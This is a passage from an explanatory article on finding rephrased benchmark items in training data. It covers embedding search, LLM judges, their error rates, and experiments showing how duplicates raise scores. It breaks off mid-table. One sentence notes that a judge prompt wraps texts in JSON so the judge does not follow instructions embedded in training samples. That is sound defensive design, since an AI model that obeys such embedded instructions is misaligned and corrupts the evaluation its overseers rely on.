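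*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* notes that multilingual models usually lose some accuracy in any single language. The best recent models may have largely avoided this loss. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) reports that Google's model had the best results on multilingual, English and code benchmarks, in tests covering more than 250 languages.

Translation between programming languages causes similar trouble. When Yang and colleagues translated HumanEval solutions from Python into C, the F1 score of the small question-and-answer model fell from 0.94 to 0.77, and CodeLlama's fell from 0.90 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Newer embeddings can find at least some such cases. Spiesberger and colleagues found a one-line C function for an MBPP task about the volume of a sphere, and Python code with a Chinese comment for a task about sorting a dictionary.

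### What a given similarity means

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how often pairs at each level of similarity are real duplicates. They had a language model label 128,408 pairs of a benchmark item and a training text, all from the closest 0.1% of matches. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8.

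Even among the closest matches, between one in seven and two in five were not duplicates. These figures are imprecise because few pairs were that similar. The researchers suggest a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, where the curve is steep. A large share of the pairs flagged at that level would not be duplicates, so the threshold is better suited to decontamination than to deciding which benchmark items to call contaminated.

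The curve shows the precision to expect at each similarity level, but not the recall. Less similar pairs are much more numerous, so they can contain most of the duplicates even if only a small share of them are duplicates. Suppose that 1,000 pairs lie above 0.8 and 80% are duplicates, while 100,000 pairs lie between 0.4 and 0.5 and 5% are duplicates. A threshold of 0.8 would then have 80% precision, but it would find only the 800 duplicates in the first group and miss the 5,000 in the second.

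Other developers can't take thresholds directly from this curve, because it covers only one embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8B, on programming tasks. It also counts semantic duplicates of every kind, and plain rewordings are probably more similar to the original than many of those duplicates.

### How many matches to check

The result of top-k retrieval depends heavily on k. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a semantic duplicate as their closest match. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked the top 100 matches in each of their five training datasets, up to 500 texts per problem, they found duplicates for 75.9%. A search with k = 1 would have missed more than 60% of these problems. The researchers expect that searching beyond the top 100 would find still more.

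Looking further down the list of matches mattered less for MBPP, where the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of tasks. An MBPP task is usually a sentence or two describing what the function should do. CodeForces problems tend to present the task through a story, for example about two players who take turns eating cakes. The closest match may then be another story about players and cakes that needs a different algorithm, while the duplicate is further down the list.

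This makes it hard to compare contamination rates across studies. Yang and colleagues used k = 1 to search some fine-tuning datasets, including the instruction sets CodeAlpaca and FLAN. A larger k might have given higher rates for these sets, although a small dataset has fewer texts that could rank above a duplicate.

Retrieving more candidates per item also creates more chances for error. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of non-duplicates, an item with 100 candidates and no real duplicate has a 63% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To reduce such errors, Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger language model recheck the pairs that the first model had accepted.

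### The cost of embedding a corpus

Almost all the computation in an embedding search goes into creating the embeddings. Comparing two embeddings takes a few thousand arithmetic operations, but creating one requires running every token of the text through a language model, which may have billions of parameters (adjustable numbers).

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 GB of text in two days on eight Nvidia H100 data-center chips, or 384 chip-hours. Less than 5 GB of the text was fine-tuning data, and the rest was their 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

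Embedding the whole pretraining corpus would take about 100 times as long, or roughly 38,000 chip-hours. That is more than six months on the same eight chips, or a day and a half on 1,000. The corpus would yield around 35 billion chunks. With 1,024 numbers per chunk and two bytes per number, their embeddings would fill about 72 terabytes, nearly three times as much as the text. A developer can avoid storing them by comparing each chunk with the benchmark items as soon as it is embedded and then discarding the embedding, but would have to embed the corpus again to check a new benchmark.

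The share of computation this adds depends on the size of the model being trained. As a rule of thumb, running a token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. The embedding model had 8 billion parameters and the Olmo 3 model in the study had 7 billion, so embedding all the pretraining data would have taken (2 × 8)/(6 × 7), or nearly 40%, of the computation needed to train Olmo 3 on it. For a model that uses 100 times as many parameters per token, the share would be about 0.4%. The largest developers could therefore easily run a complete search, but it could use a good part of a small developer's training budget.

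Small developers sometimes limit embedding search to save computation. In *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a team at the carmaker Xpeng describes a 654-million-parameter model for robots and cars. The team ran an embedding search only on its fine-tuning data, several million conversations, and passed every pair with a similarity above 0.8 to a language model and then to human reviewers. For the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data, it relied on 5-gram overlap. Embedding those tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would have taken about four times as much computation as training the team's own model. A 600-million-parameter embedding model would have needed about a third of the training computation, but its matches would probably have been less accurate.

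### Relying on embeddings alone

By 2023, developers were using embeddings to look for contamination. Yang and colleagues cite two examples from that year: Platypus, a family of fine-tuned models, and phi-1, a small programming model from Microsoft. The phi-1 team found synthetic training examples that resembled HumanEval tasks but that n-gram search had missed.

Some later checks still used embeddings alone, without further review by a language model. In *From Amateur to Master*, Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write about 32 million tokens of textbooks and exercises on five MMLU subjects, then trained small Llama models on them. Accuracy in those subjects rose by about three percentage points. Text written to teach MMLU's subjects could easily reproduce its questions, so the researchers found the closest MMLU item to each generated sample and removed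 samples with a similarity above 0.9.

They also reported what share of the samples reached 0.8. The percentages work out to 25 of 20,685 samples, or 0.12%, and Neema and colleagues concluded that there was little or no contamination. In their view, even the matches above 0.9 covered topics that anyone studying the subject would meet. They published one matched pair for each subject:

| Generated text | MMLU item | Similarity | Above 0.9? |
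|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the primary difference between classical conditioning and operant conditioning?" | "What is the major difference between classical and operant conditioning?" | 0.987 | Yes |
| "What is a sampling distribution, and how is it constructed?" | "What is a sampling distribution?" | 0.929 | Yes |
| Asks for the main consequence of leaving a relevant variable out of a regression | Asks which of several statements about leaving out a relevant variable are true | 0.846 | No |
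| Asks how many committees of 5 a club of 15 can form, then how many if the members have set roles | Asks how many committees of 5 can be formed from 15 people | 0.834 | No |
| "What fundamental economic problem does microeconomics primarily address?" | "The primary focus of microeconomics is" | 0.831 | No |

The first pair is a rephrased sample by any definition, and it scored above the 0.9 threshold. The committee problem scored below the threshold, even though it contains the whole MMLU question with the same numbers, so anyone who had learned to solve it could answer the test item. The score was probably lower because the second half of the generated problem moved its embedding away from that of the shorter question.

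The count at 0.8 is decent evidence that close rewordings were rare in the generated text. It is much weaker evidence about looser duplicates, many of which may score below 0.8, as they did in Olmo 3's data. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because the committee problem scores lower than the regression question, which only partly overlaps with its test item, and almost the same as the microeconomics question, which is only on the same topic as its test item. Telling these cases apart requires reading both texts.

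## How does a language model judge whether a text is a rephrasing?

Developers can give a language model a benchmark item and a training text and ask whether the two are the same problem in different words. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. A judge could detect that the generated committee problem contains the whole MMLU question, which a similarity score doesn't show. But judging one pair takes far more computation than comparing two embeddings, so developers first use a similarity search to choose which pairs to check.

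### The LLM decontaminator

Yang and colleagues proposed an early version of this method, which they named the LLM decontaminator. It handles one benchmark item at a time:

1. An embedding search finds the k training texts most similar to the item.
2. A program puts the item and one of these texts into a fixed prompt that asks for a comparison.
3. A strong language model, such as GPT-4, answers True or False. "True" means that the training text may be a rephrased sample of the item.
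4. If the answer is True, the program adds the pair to a list. It then returns to step 2 with the next of the k texts.

The method returns a list of pairs, so a developer can read each flagged text next to the item it matched before deleting anything. It also needs no similarity threshold.

LMSYS's *Catch me if you can!*, a blog post by the same researchers, shows how to run the published tool. The user supplies the training data and the benchmark as files with one text per line. In the post's example, Sentence-BERT, a family of small embedding models, searches for similar texts, and GPT-4 judges whether they are rephrasings. The user can replace either model, which is useful because much better ones have appeared since 2023.

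The embedding search greatly reduces the number of calls to the language model. HumanEval has 164 items, and one of the training sets that Yang and colleagues searched was a sample of 500,000 texts from The Stack, a collection of open-source code. Judging every possible pair would take 164 × 500,000 = 82 million calls, compared with 164 if the model judges only the most similar training text for each item (k = 1). The number of calls depends only on k and the number of benchmark items, so a larger training set would take longer to embed but would not require more calls.

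Checking costs more when the benchmark is large or the search returns many candidates per question. With one candidate per question (k = 1), MMLU's 14,042 test questions need 14,042 calls. The CodeForces search by Spiesberger and colleagues returned up to 500 candidates per problem and produced as many as 234,000 pairs.

### How the judge compared with other methods

Yang and colleagues tested the judge on the same sets of pairs as the embedding models. Each set had 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random ones. Matching 10-grams scored zero on all nine sets, and the other methods had these F1 scores:

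| Test set | Small English question-and-answer embeddings | Multilingual embeddings (MMLU) or CodeLlama embeddings (HumanEval) | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, reworded | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Algebra, in Chinese | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology, reworded | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| US history, reworded | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
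| US history, in Chinese | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| HumanEval, reworded | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.995 |
| HumanEval, in C | 0.774 | 0.438 | 0.974 |
| HumanEval, in JavaScript | 0.788 | 0.503 | 0.980 |

Embeddings did better than the judge on the reworded algebra and sociology questions, and the multilingual model also did better on the Chinese sociology questions and, barely, on the Chinese history questions. The judge's advantage is that it scored at least 0.940 on every set, while the English and multilingual embedding models each failed almost completely on at least one.

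On the MMLU sets, the judge flagged none of the random pairs, so its precision was 1 and its only errors were missed duplicates. In that case F1 equals 2r/(1 + r), where r is the recall. The judge's F1 of 0.940 on the sociology questions therefore means a recall of about 0.89, or roughly 11 missed questions out of 100. Embeddings made only about three errors of any kind on the same questions. If the judge also flagged no random pairs on HumanEval, it missed one program reworded in Python, five in C and four in JavaScript.

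These results probably overstate how well the judge would do on real data. Two MMLU questions picked at random usually have little in common, so a much weaker model could tell them apart. In practice, the judge is given only the closest matches from hundreds of thousands of texts, and many of those resemble the benchmark item without duplicating it. The absence of false positives on random pairs is very weak evidence of high precision on these closer pairs.

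The test also gave every method ready-made pairs. In a real search, a duplicate that the embedding search misses never reaches the judge, so the method's overall recall cannot exceed that of the search. A third problem is that Yang and colleagues suggest using GPT-4 both to write the rephrased samples and to judge them. A model may recognize its own rewordings more easily than those from another source.

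There is also some doubt about what "True" means. Among the pairs that the tool flagged in public datasets were these:

- A file in The Stack contains a HumanEval task about "happy" strings word for word.
- A text in StarCoder-Data, another code collection, repeats the task of checking whether a number is a perfect cube. It then gives a faulty solution and asks which line has the error.
- A prompt in the WizardLM instruction set asks for a definition of "nuclear family". The matching MMLU question asks which of four definitions is correct.

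The first is a copy, the second is a copy with a wrong solution attached, and the third is a general question about the same fact. All three get the same verdict, though a developer might want to treat them differently.

### Labels instead of true or false

Newer judges choose from a set of labels. Spiesberger and colleagues gave each pair to Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model from Google, which returned a label, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the pair was a semantic duplicate, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a written explanation. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, used a different set of labels for its own language models, as described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows:

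| Relation between the texts | Spiesberger and colleagues | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
|---|---|---|
| The training text repeats the test item almost word for word | Exact (duplicate) | Direct copy (contaminating) |
| Both pose the same task in different words | Equivalent (duplicate) | Paraphrase (contaminating) |
| The training task includes the test task | Subset (duplicate) | Answer leakage (contaminating) |
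| The training task covers only part of the test task | Superset (not a duplicate) | No separate label |
| Both need the same method or insight | Related (not a duplicate; CodeForces only) | Method leakage (contaminating) |
| Both are on the same topic | Unrelated | Style overlap (harmless) |
| The texts have nothing in common | Unrelated | No contamination |

The words "subset" and "superset" describe the test item. If a training problem asks for the sum and the average of a list, and the test item asks only for the sum, the test item is a subset and the pair counts as a duplicate. If the two problems are reversed, the test item is a superset, and someone who had learned only to compute the sum would still have to work out the average.

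The two schemes differ most in how they classify problems that share a method but not details such as the numbers. NVIDIA's judge can mark these problems as contaminating, while Spiesberger's can label them "related", which does not count as a duplicate. The two pipelines would therefore produce different counts even if neither judge made a mistake.

### What the prompts ask

Spiesberger and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each benchmark. For MBPP's short Python tasks, they told the model to compare the tasks and ignore any code. They also told it to count mathematically equivalent tasks as duplicates, and gave the example of adding the numbers from 1 to n and adding them from n down to 1.

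The prompt for CodeForces problems breaks the comparison into steps because these problems wrap the task in a story. The model first checks whether the training text is a complete problem, and labels fragments and bare code as unrelated. It then looks for copied text, strips away the story, identifies the key insight, and compares what remains. Two problems don't count as related just because they share a common technique, such as searching a graph level by level.

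A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the pairs that the first model had accepted. Its prompt includes the first model's explanation, with a warning that the explanation may be wrong. This second check should remove some false positives, but its criterion is rather loose. The training problem only has to provide significant insight needed for a major part of the test problem. A training problem could meet this criterion without satisfying the researchers' definition, under which learning to solve the training problem must be enough to solve the test problem.

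NVIDIA's prompt asks whether having the training text would give a model an unfair advantage on the benchmark question. The judge chooses a label, rates the severity from 0 (harmless to keep) to 4 (must be removed), and rates its confidence in that severity rating. The pipeline deletes a training sample only if it has a contaminating label and a severity of at least 3. The judge can therefore record that two problems share a method without causing the training text to be deleted, if the advantage is small.

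The prompt requires the judge to write one sentence of reasoning before the label, because a language model generates text from left to right and reasoning written after the label could not affect it. The prompt also wraps both texts in JSON, a standard data format that marks where each text begins and ends. Training data contain many instructions, and the judge might otherwise follow one instead of assessing the sample that contains it.

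### How often judges are wrong

Spiesberger and colleagues labeled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with the first model's. The model recognized at least 96% of the exact and equivalent pairs. It did worse on subsets, missing 30.4% of them for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted no more than 5.5% of any kind of non-duplicate as duplicates.

The judge is good at recognizing rewordings, but weaker when the test task is part of a larger one. The judge's instructions may explain part of this weakness on MBPP. The researchers counted a pair as a subset if the training program contained a working version of the test program, but they had told the judge to ignore code.

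These rates are rough because each label had only about 20 pairs. The model judged each pair ten times, so the 20 unrelated MBPP pairs gave 200 verdicts. It wrongly called the pair duplicates in nine of them (4.5%), and all nine could have come from a single pair.

The repeated verdicts also show how consistent the judge is. The researchers measured this with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

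P is how often two verdicts on the same pair agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A judge that always gives the same pair the same verdict has a kappa of 1, and one that picks labels at random has a kappa of about 0. Kappa was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP. Some of the CodeForces disagreement is harmless. For example, the judge labeled 61% of the hand-labeled "equivalent" pairs "exact", but both labels count as duplicates. Kappa doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that made the same mistake every time would also have a kappa of 1.

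NVIDIA ran a much larger test with about 14,000 artificial duplicates. Its team altered every question from two benchmarks in 13 ways and at four strengths. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has computer terminal tasks for AI agents, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and translations, so the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, could not benefit from recognizing its own style.

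For non-duplicates, the team used questions from other benchmarks in the same field: 731 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge wrongly flagged only one of these 12,763 texts. It found 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions. Embedding similarity alone found 61.2% and 47.4%, respectively, when the threshold was set high enough to avoid flagging any non-duplicates.

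Recall depended heavily on the kind of alteration. These figures count a duplicate as found if the judge, the embeddings or the n-grams caught it:

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Buried among other questions | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Cropped to the beginning | 90.2% | 68.8% |
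| Restated in more general terms | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The low figures at the bottom are less worrying than they look, because a question with most of its words deleted may no longer be recognizable. A training text in that state would probably do little harm, but the test still counts it as a missed duplicate. The result for translated GPQA questions is more worrying, because a good translation keeps everything a model would need to learn the answer.

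NVIDIA's non-duplicate pairs are harder to judge than random pairs because both questions come from the same field. They may still be easier than the candidates that a real contamination search finds. The GPQA question closest to a given MMLU-Pro question is often not very similar to it, whereas a search through millions of training samples can find several that differ from a benchmark item only in a crucial detail.

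### Why precision depends on the candidates

A judge's precision, like that of any search, depends on how rare duplicates are among the pairs it checks. Let p be the share of candidate pairs that are real duplicates, r the judge's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of non-duplicates that it accepts. Then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose that a judge has a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%, close to the figures that Spiesberger and colleagues measured for rewordings. For 10,000 candidate pairs, the formula gives:

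| Real duplicates among the candidates | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | about 545 | 15% |
| 10% | 960 | 495 | 66% |
| 40% | 3,840 | 330 | 92% |

Both ends of the table occur in practice. In Spiesberger's data, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. For MBPP, 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates. When a developer searches further down the list to find more duplicates, a smaller share of the candidates sent to the judge are duplicates.

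If a second judge rejected nine-tenths of the false positives and kept 96% of the real duplicates, about 92 real duplicates and 54 false ones would remain in the 1% case, and precision would rise from 15% to 63%. The improvement would be smaller if both judges made the same mistakes, which is a real possibility with two Gemini models when the second is given the first one's reasoning.

With only the first judge, almost any benchmark item could look contaminated. That judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs, so an item with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99% chance of at least one false match if the errors were independent. The problem is less severe if the errors are concentrated in a few confusing pairs, but a single accepted pair is still weak evidence until someone has checked it.

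### Checking embedding matches in practice

Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, show how much an LLM judge can change the result of an embedding search. Before training a chat model for cybersecurity, they searched ten public fine-tuning datasets for items from general and security benchmarks.

The team first searched for exact copies, then for texts in which matching 8-grams covered more than half of the benchmark item, and then used embeddings to find looser matches. They began with similarities between 0.75 and 0.95, but raised the lower limit to 0.8 because too many of the weaker matches were merely about the same subject. For instance, a question about what could go wrong if a developer uses "==" to compare two strings in a security check matched, with a score above 0.75, a training text that explains the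 difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript. Finally, an LLM judge checked a subset of the matches.

The table gives the share of each benchmark's items that had a match:

| Benchmark | Training set | Embeddings alone | Confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OpenOrca | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| GSM8K | Tülu 3 | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| MATH | Tülu 3 | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| HumanEval | Tülu 3 | 100% | 46.3% |
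| CyberMetric-500 (security) | Tülu 3 | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| MATH | Open-Platypus | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| CTIBench-RCM (security) | Primus-Reasoning | 91.5% | 74.9% |

The last two rows are a useful check because these training sets contain benchmark material, as their creators had disclosed. The judge confirmed most of the matches in those rows but fewer than half in the others, and fewer than one in a hundred for GSM8K in OpenOrca. Part of each drop may come from matches that were never judged, since the team ran the judge on only a subset.

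Weerawardhena and colleagues suggest that embeddings do badly on security text because the embedding models were trained on little of it and treat shared vocabulary as shared content. That can't be the whole explanation, since the effect was even larger for grade-school arithmetic. Word problems about buying, sharing and selling things may resemble each other too closely for embeddings to distinguish.

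Even the confirmed figures need some caution when they are low, because the report gives no error rate for its judge. If the judge wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-duplicates, and each flagged GSM8K item in Tülu 3 had one candidate, false positives would make up about 4.6% of the benchmark (0.055 × 83%), enough to account for the entire 4.4% confirmed. The same error rate could not explain the 46.3% for HumanEval.

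The upper limit of 0.95 can also exclude rephrased samples. The team excluded closer matches, reasoning that the exact search had already caught them, but two texts can have nearly the same meaning in different words. The two questions about classical and operant conditioning that Neema and colleagues published had a similarity of 0.987, though with a different embedding model. At that score, the embedding search would exclude the pair as too similar. The other layers would also miss it, because it is not an exact copy and has no run of eight matching words. Very close matches cause no problems for a judge, so there is little reason to set an upper limit.

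### A larger pipeline

NVIDIA's pipeline searches training data for 30 benchmarks with about 30,000 questions in total. It reduces each training sample to its problem statement and removes text that recurs throughout the dataset. It then splits the sample and the benchmark question into overlapping windows of 512 bytes (about 80 English words) and embeds each window. The similarity score is the highest similarity between any sample window and any question window.

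For each benchmark question, the pipeline shortlists the 20 samples with the best combined score for embeddings and n-grams, plus the top two for each measure alone. A question and sample go to the judge only if their embedding similarity is at least 0.75 or at least half of the question's n-grams appear in the sample. Because the judge checks so few pairs, NVIDIA could use a much stronger model than it could have used on the whole dataset.

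The judge rated about 3% of these candidates as severe contamination, and the pipeline removed 20,671 samples, or about 0.09% of the data. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of real candidates, about a third of the flagged pairs are mistakes. At the false-positive rate in NVIDIA's test, one in more than 12,000, almost none are. The true rate is probably in between, because real candidates are closer matches than the test's non-duplicates were.

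Some contaminated samples would be very hard to find without an LLM judge. Several problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, appeared in Chinese with the question altered, for example so that the answer became the sum of the original answer's numerator and denominator. Such a sample has a different final answer and shares almost no n-grams with the test item, but training on it still teaches a model the solution. Other samples were longer problems in which an intermediate step was the answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

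According to its documentation, the pipeline can miss some rephrased or leaked samples. It never removes a sample outside the shortlist, so if a question has many rephrasings, some could remain in the data. The judge receives at most 8,000 characters of each text, taken from the beginning and the end, so it could miss a match in the middle of a very long prompt. The pipeline also compares only problem statements, so it won't detect a sample that leaks the benchmark's answers without its questions.

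### Training a cheaper judge

A cheaper judge would allow a longer shortlist. Spiesberger and colleagues used the labels from their Gemini judge to fine-tune two smaller open-weight models as duplicate classifiers, one for each benchmark. They trained each on about 13,000 pairs, 9% of which were duplicates, and tested it on pairs that it had not seen:

| | MBPP | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b |
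| Duplicates in the test | 140 of 560 | 128 of 512 |
| Duplicates found | 125 | 107 |
| False positives | 3 | 3 |
| Precision | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| Recall | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

These scores measure agreement with the Gemini judge, not with a human. If Gemini overlooked a certain kind of subset, a classifier that learned to overlook it too would still score perfectly. Precision also depends on the share of pairs that are duplicates, which was a quarter in the test set. The MBPP classifier wrongly accepted three of 420 non-duplicates, or 0.7%. If only 1% of the candidates were duplicates, that error rate would reduce its precision from 98% to about 56%. This estimate is based on just three errors, so the real figure could be quite a bit higher or lower.

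Still, 56% is far better than the 15% in the earlier example, and a developer cleaning data before training can tolerate losing one harmless text for each duplicate removed. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend releasing a small open model of this kind, which developers could use instead of a similarity threshold to filter a corpus. They describe their own classifiers as a first step. They trained each one on pairs from a single programming benchmark, so a general filter would also need labeled examples from mathematics, science and other subjects, preferably some of them labeled by people.

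## Does training on rephrased questions raise scores, and what should count as contamination?

Filtering out rephrased samples takes computation and removes some harmless text, so a developer needs to know whether those samples raise scores. Researchers test this by training a model on reworded benchmark items and then testing it on the originals. Scores often rise, though by very different amounts. Sometimes they rise just as much on items that the training data did not cover, which makes it hard to decide what should count as contamination.

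### Training on a whole rephrased test set

In 2023, Yang and colleagues ran such experiments on Llama 2 and CodeLlama, two families of open-weight models from Meta. They fine-tuned each model either on a rephrased version of an entire test set or on the test set itself, then measured its accuracy on the original questions:

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on the rephrased test set | After training on the test set itself |
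|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 45.3 | 88.5 | 100 |
| MMLU | Llama 2, 13 billion | 54.8 | 89.9 | 100 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.6 | 86.7 | 100 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2, 13 billion | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama, 7 billion | 32.9 | 67.7 | 100 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama, 13 billion | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval, below both fine-tuned CodeLlama models. The rephrased MMLU questions in the table kept their original answer options. When the researchers reworded the options too, the scores were somewhat lower, at 82.0 and 85.9.

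Translated questions also raised MMLU scores. Models trained on Chinese versions of the questions scored 91.1 and 93.7. When the answer options were in Chinese too, they scored 74.3 and 80.9. Translated programs raised scores less. Training on HumanEval solutions in C raised scores by about 12 points, and training on a mixture of five programming languages raised them by 27 and 31 points.

The models in these experiments trained on the whole rephrased test set, and for MMLU they went through it 16 times. That is far more exposure than a model gets from a few reworded questions among trillions of other tokens. The results therefore show how much rephrased samples can raise a score, but not how much they do in practice.

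The experiments also had no held-out questions, so it's unclear how much of any score increase came from learning these particular answers. After 16 passes over 14,042 multiple-choice questions, a model has probably also become better at answering such questions in general.

*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about images also scored higher on the original benchmark questions after training on paraphrases of them.

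### Training on half a benchmark

To tell these effects apart, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. If scores rise only on the seen half, the model has learned particular items, but if they also rise on the unseen half, it has become better at that kind of problem.

They also tested each model on a control benchmark, a different test from a similar field. A gain there suggests the model has learned something broader. The researchers call generalization shallow if it extends to duplicates of the training problems and new problems of the same kind, but no further.

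For each training problem, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a worked solution for Olmo to learn from. The main results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
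| MuSR | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, clues reordered, subject changed | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
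| MBPP | Reworded tasks, different programs | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The controls were True Detective, a set of detective puzzles, for MuSR; ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic; and HumanEval for MBPP.

#### MuSR

A program generated each MuSR mystery, a long story with two suspects, from a tree of facts. To make duplicates, the researchers generated new stories from the same trees. For two other versions, they first changed branches that don't affect the answer, one branch in the first version and several in the second. Training on any of the three kinds raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, as much as training on exact copies did.

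The model seems to have learned how to solve mysteries of this type, probably from the worked solutions. It did not need to recognize particular mysteries. Models fine-tuned on solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gets 91.6% of the mysteries right, reached 86% to 88%. Models fine-tuned on solutions written by GPT-4.1 mini, which gets 84%, reached only about 82%.

If scores improve equally on seen and unseen mysteries, then having a duplicate of a given mystery in the training data made no difference. Training on newly invented mysteries might have worked just as well, but the published comparison doesn't include such a run. The MuSR result is strong evidence that practice on test-like problems raises the score, but much weaker evidence that duplicates have any special effect.

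The control score stayed flat, which fits shallow generalization. But Olmo 3 does little better than chance on True Detective, so the puzzles may be too hard for a modest improvement to show. Scores on six general benchmarks also moved by less than 1.5 points.

#### ZebraLogic

Training on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the unseen half. Training on semantic duplicates, made either by rewording the puzzles or by reordering their clues and replacing colors with shapes, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, which is within the range of chance. Duplicates with all three changes lowered accuracy by almost nine points on both halves.

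Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles and their solutions too different in style from the test. Whatever the reason, these duplicates did not raise the score, even though they kept the logic of the original puzzles. A training text can therefore count as a semantic duplicate of a test item without improving a model's performance on it.

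Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half the benchmark. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were therefore not new to the model, and the experiment could only measure the effect of additional exposure.

#### MBPP

Training on exact copies of half of MBPP's programming tasks led to almost pure memorization. Scores rose by 16.6 points on that half and only 2.4 on the unseen half. Training on reworded tasks with different programs raised scores by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half.

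The duplicates also raised the HumanEval control by 11.7 points, so this generalization was not shallow. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, an earlier version of the same paper, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) guess that the variety of their duplicates forced the model to generalize. They had generated five rewordings and five programs per task, with a comment above each line of code. Such data may simply be good material for teaching a model to program.

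These gains are less certain than those on MuSR because the samples were small. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain on unseen tasks could easily be chance. The evidence for the HumanEval gain is somewhat better, since that gain is about twice its standard error. Olmo 3's training data also contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP test task before the experiment began, so the model's starting score on MBPP may have been inflated.

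#### Texts that are similar but not duplicates

The researchers also trained Olmo on texts that were close to benchmark items by cosine similarity but were not duplicates. This barely changed the scores on MuSR and MBPP but cut the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. If these near-misses don't make scores less valid, a developer gains nothing by deleting them, which is a reason to check embedding matches with an LLM judge.

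However, the comparison is fairly weak. The closest texts to MuSR's mysteries had a similarity of only about 0.4 and were not mysteries. They also came from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, so the model had already trained on them once. A better test would use new problems that closely resemble the benchmark's but need a different solution.

### A more realistic dose

Real training data mixes duplicates with much other text. To imitate this, Spiesberger and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 seen mysteries. They estimate that duplicates of a given MBPP task occur at the same rate, four per 10,000, in Olmo 3's data.

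They trained three base models on this mixture: Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. For comparison, they trained each model on the original 10,000 examples and on a mixture with four exact copies of each seen mystery. After ten passes through the data, the results were:

| Model | Mysteries | Before fine-tuning | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
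| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
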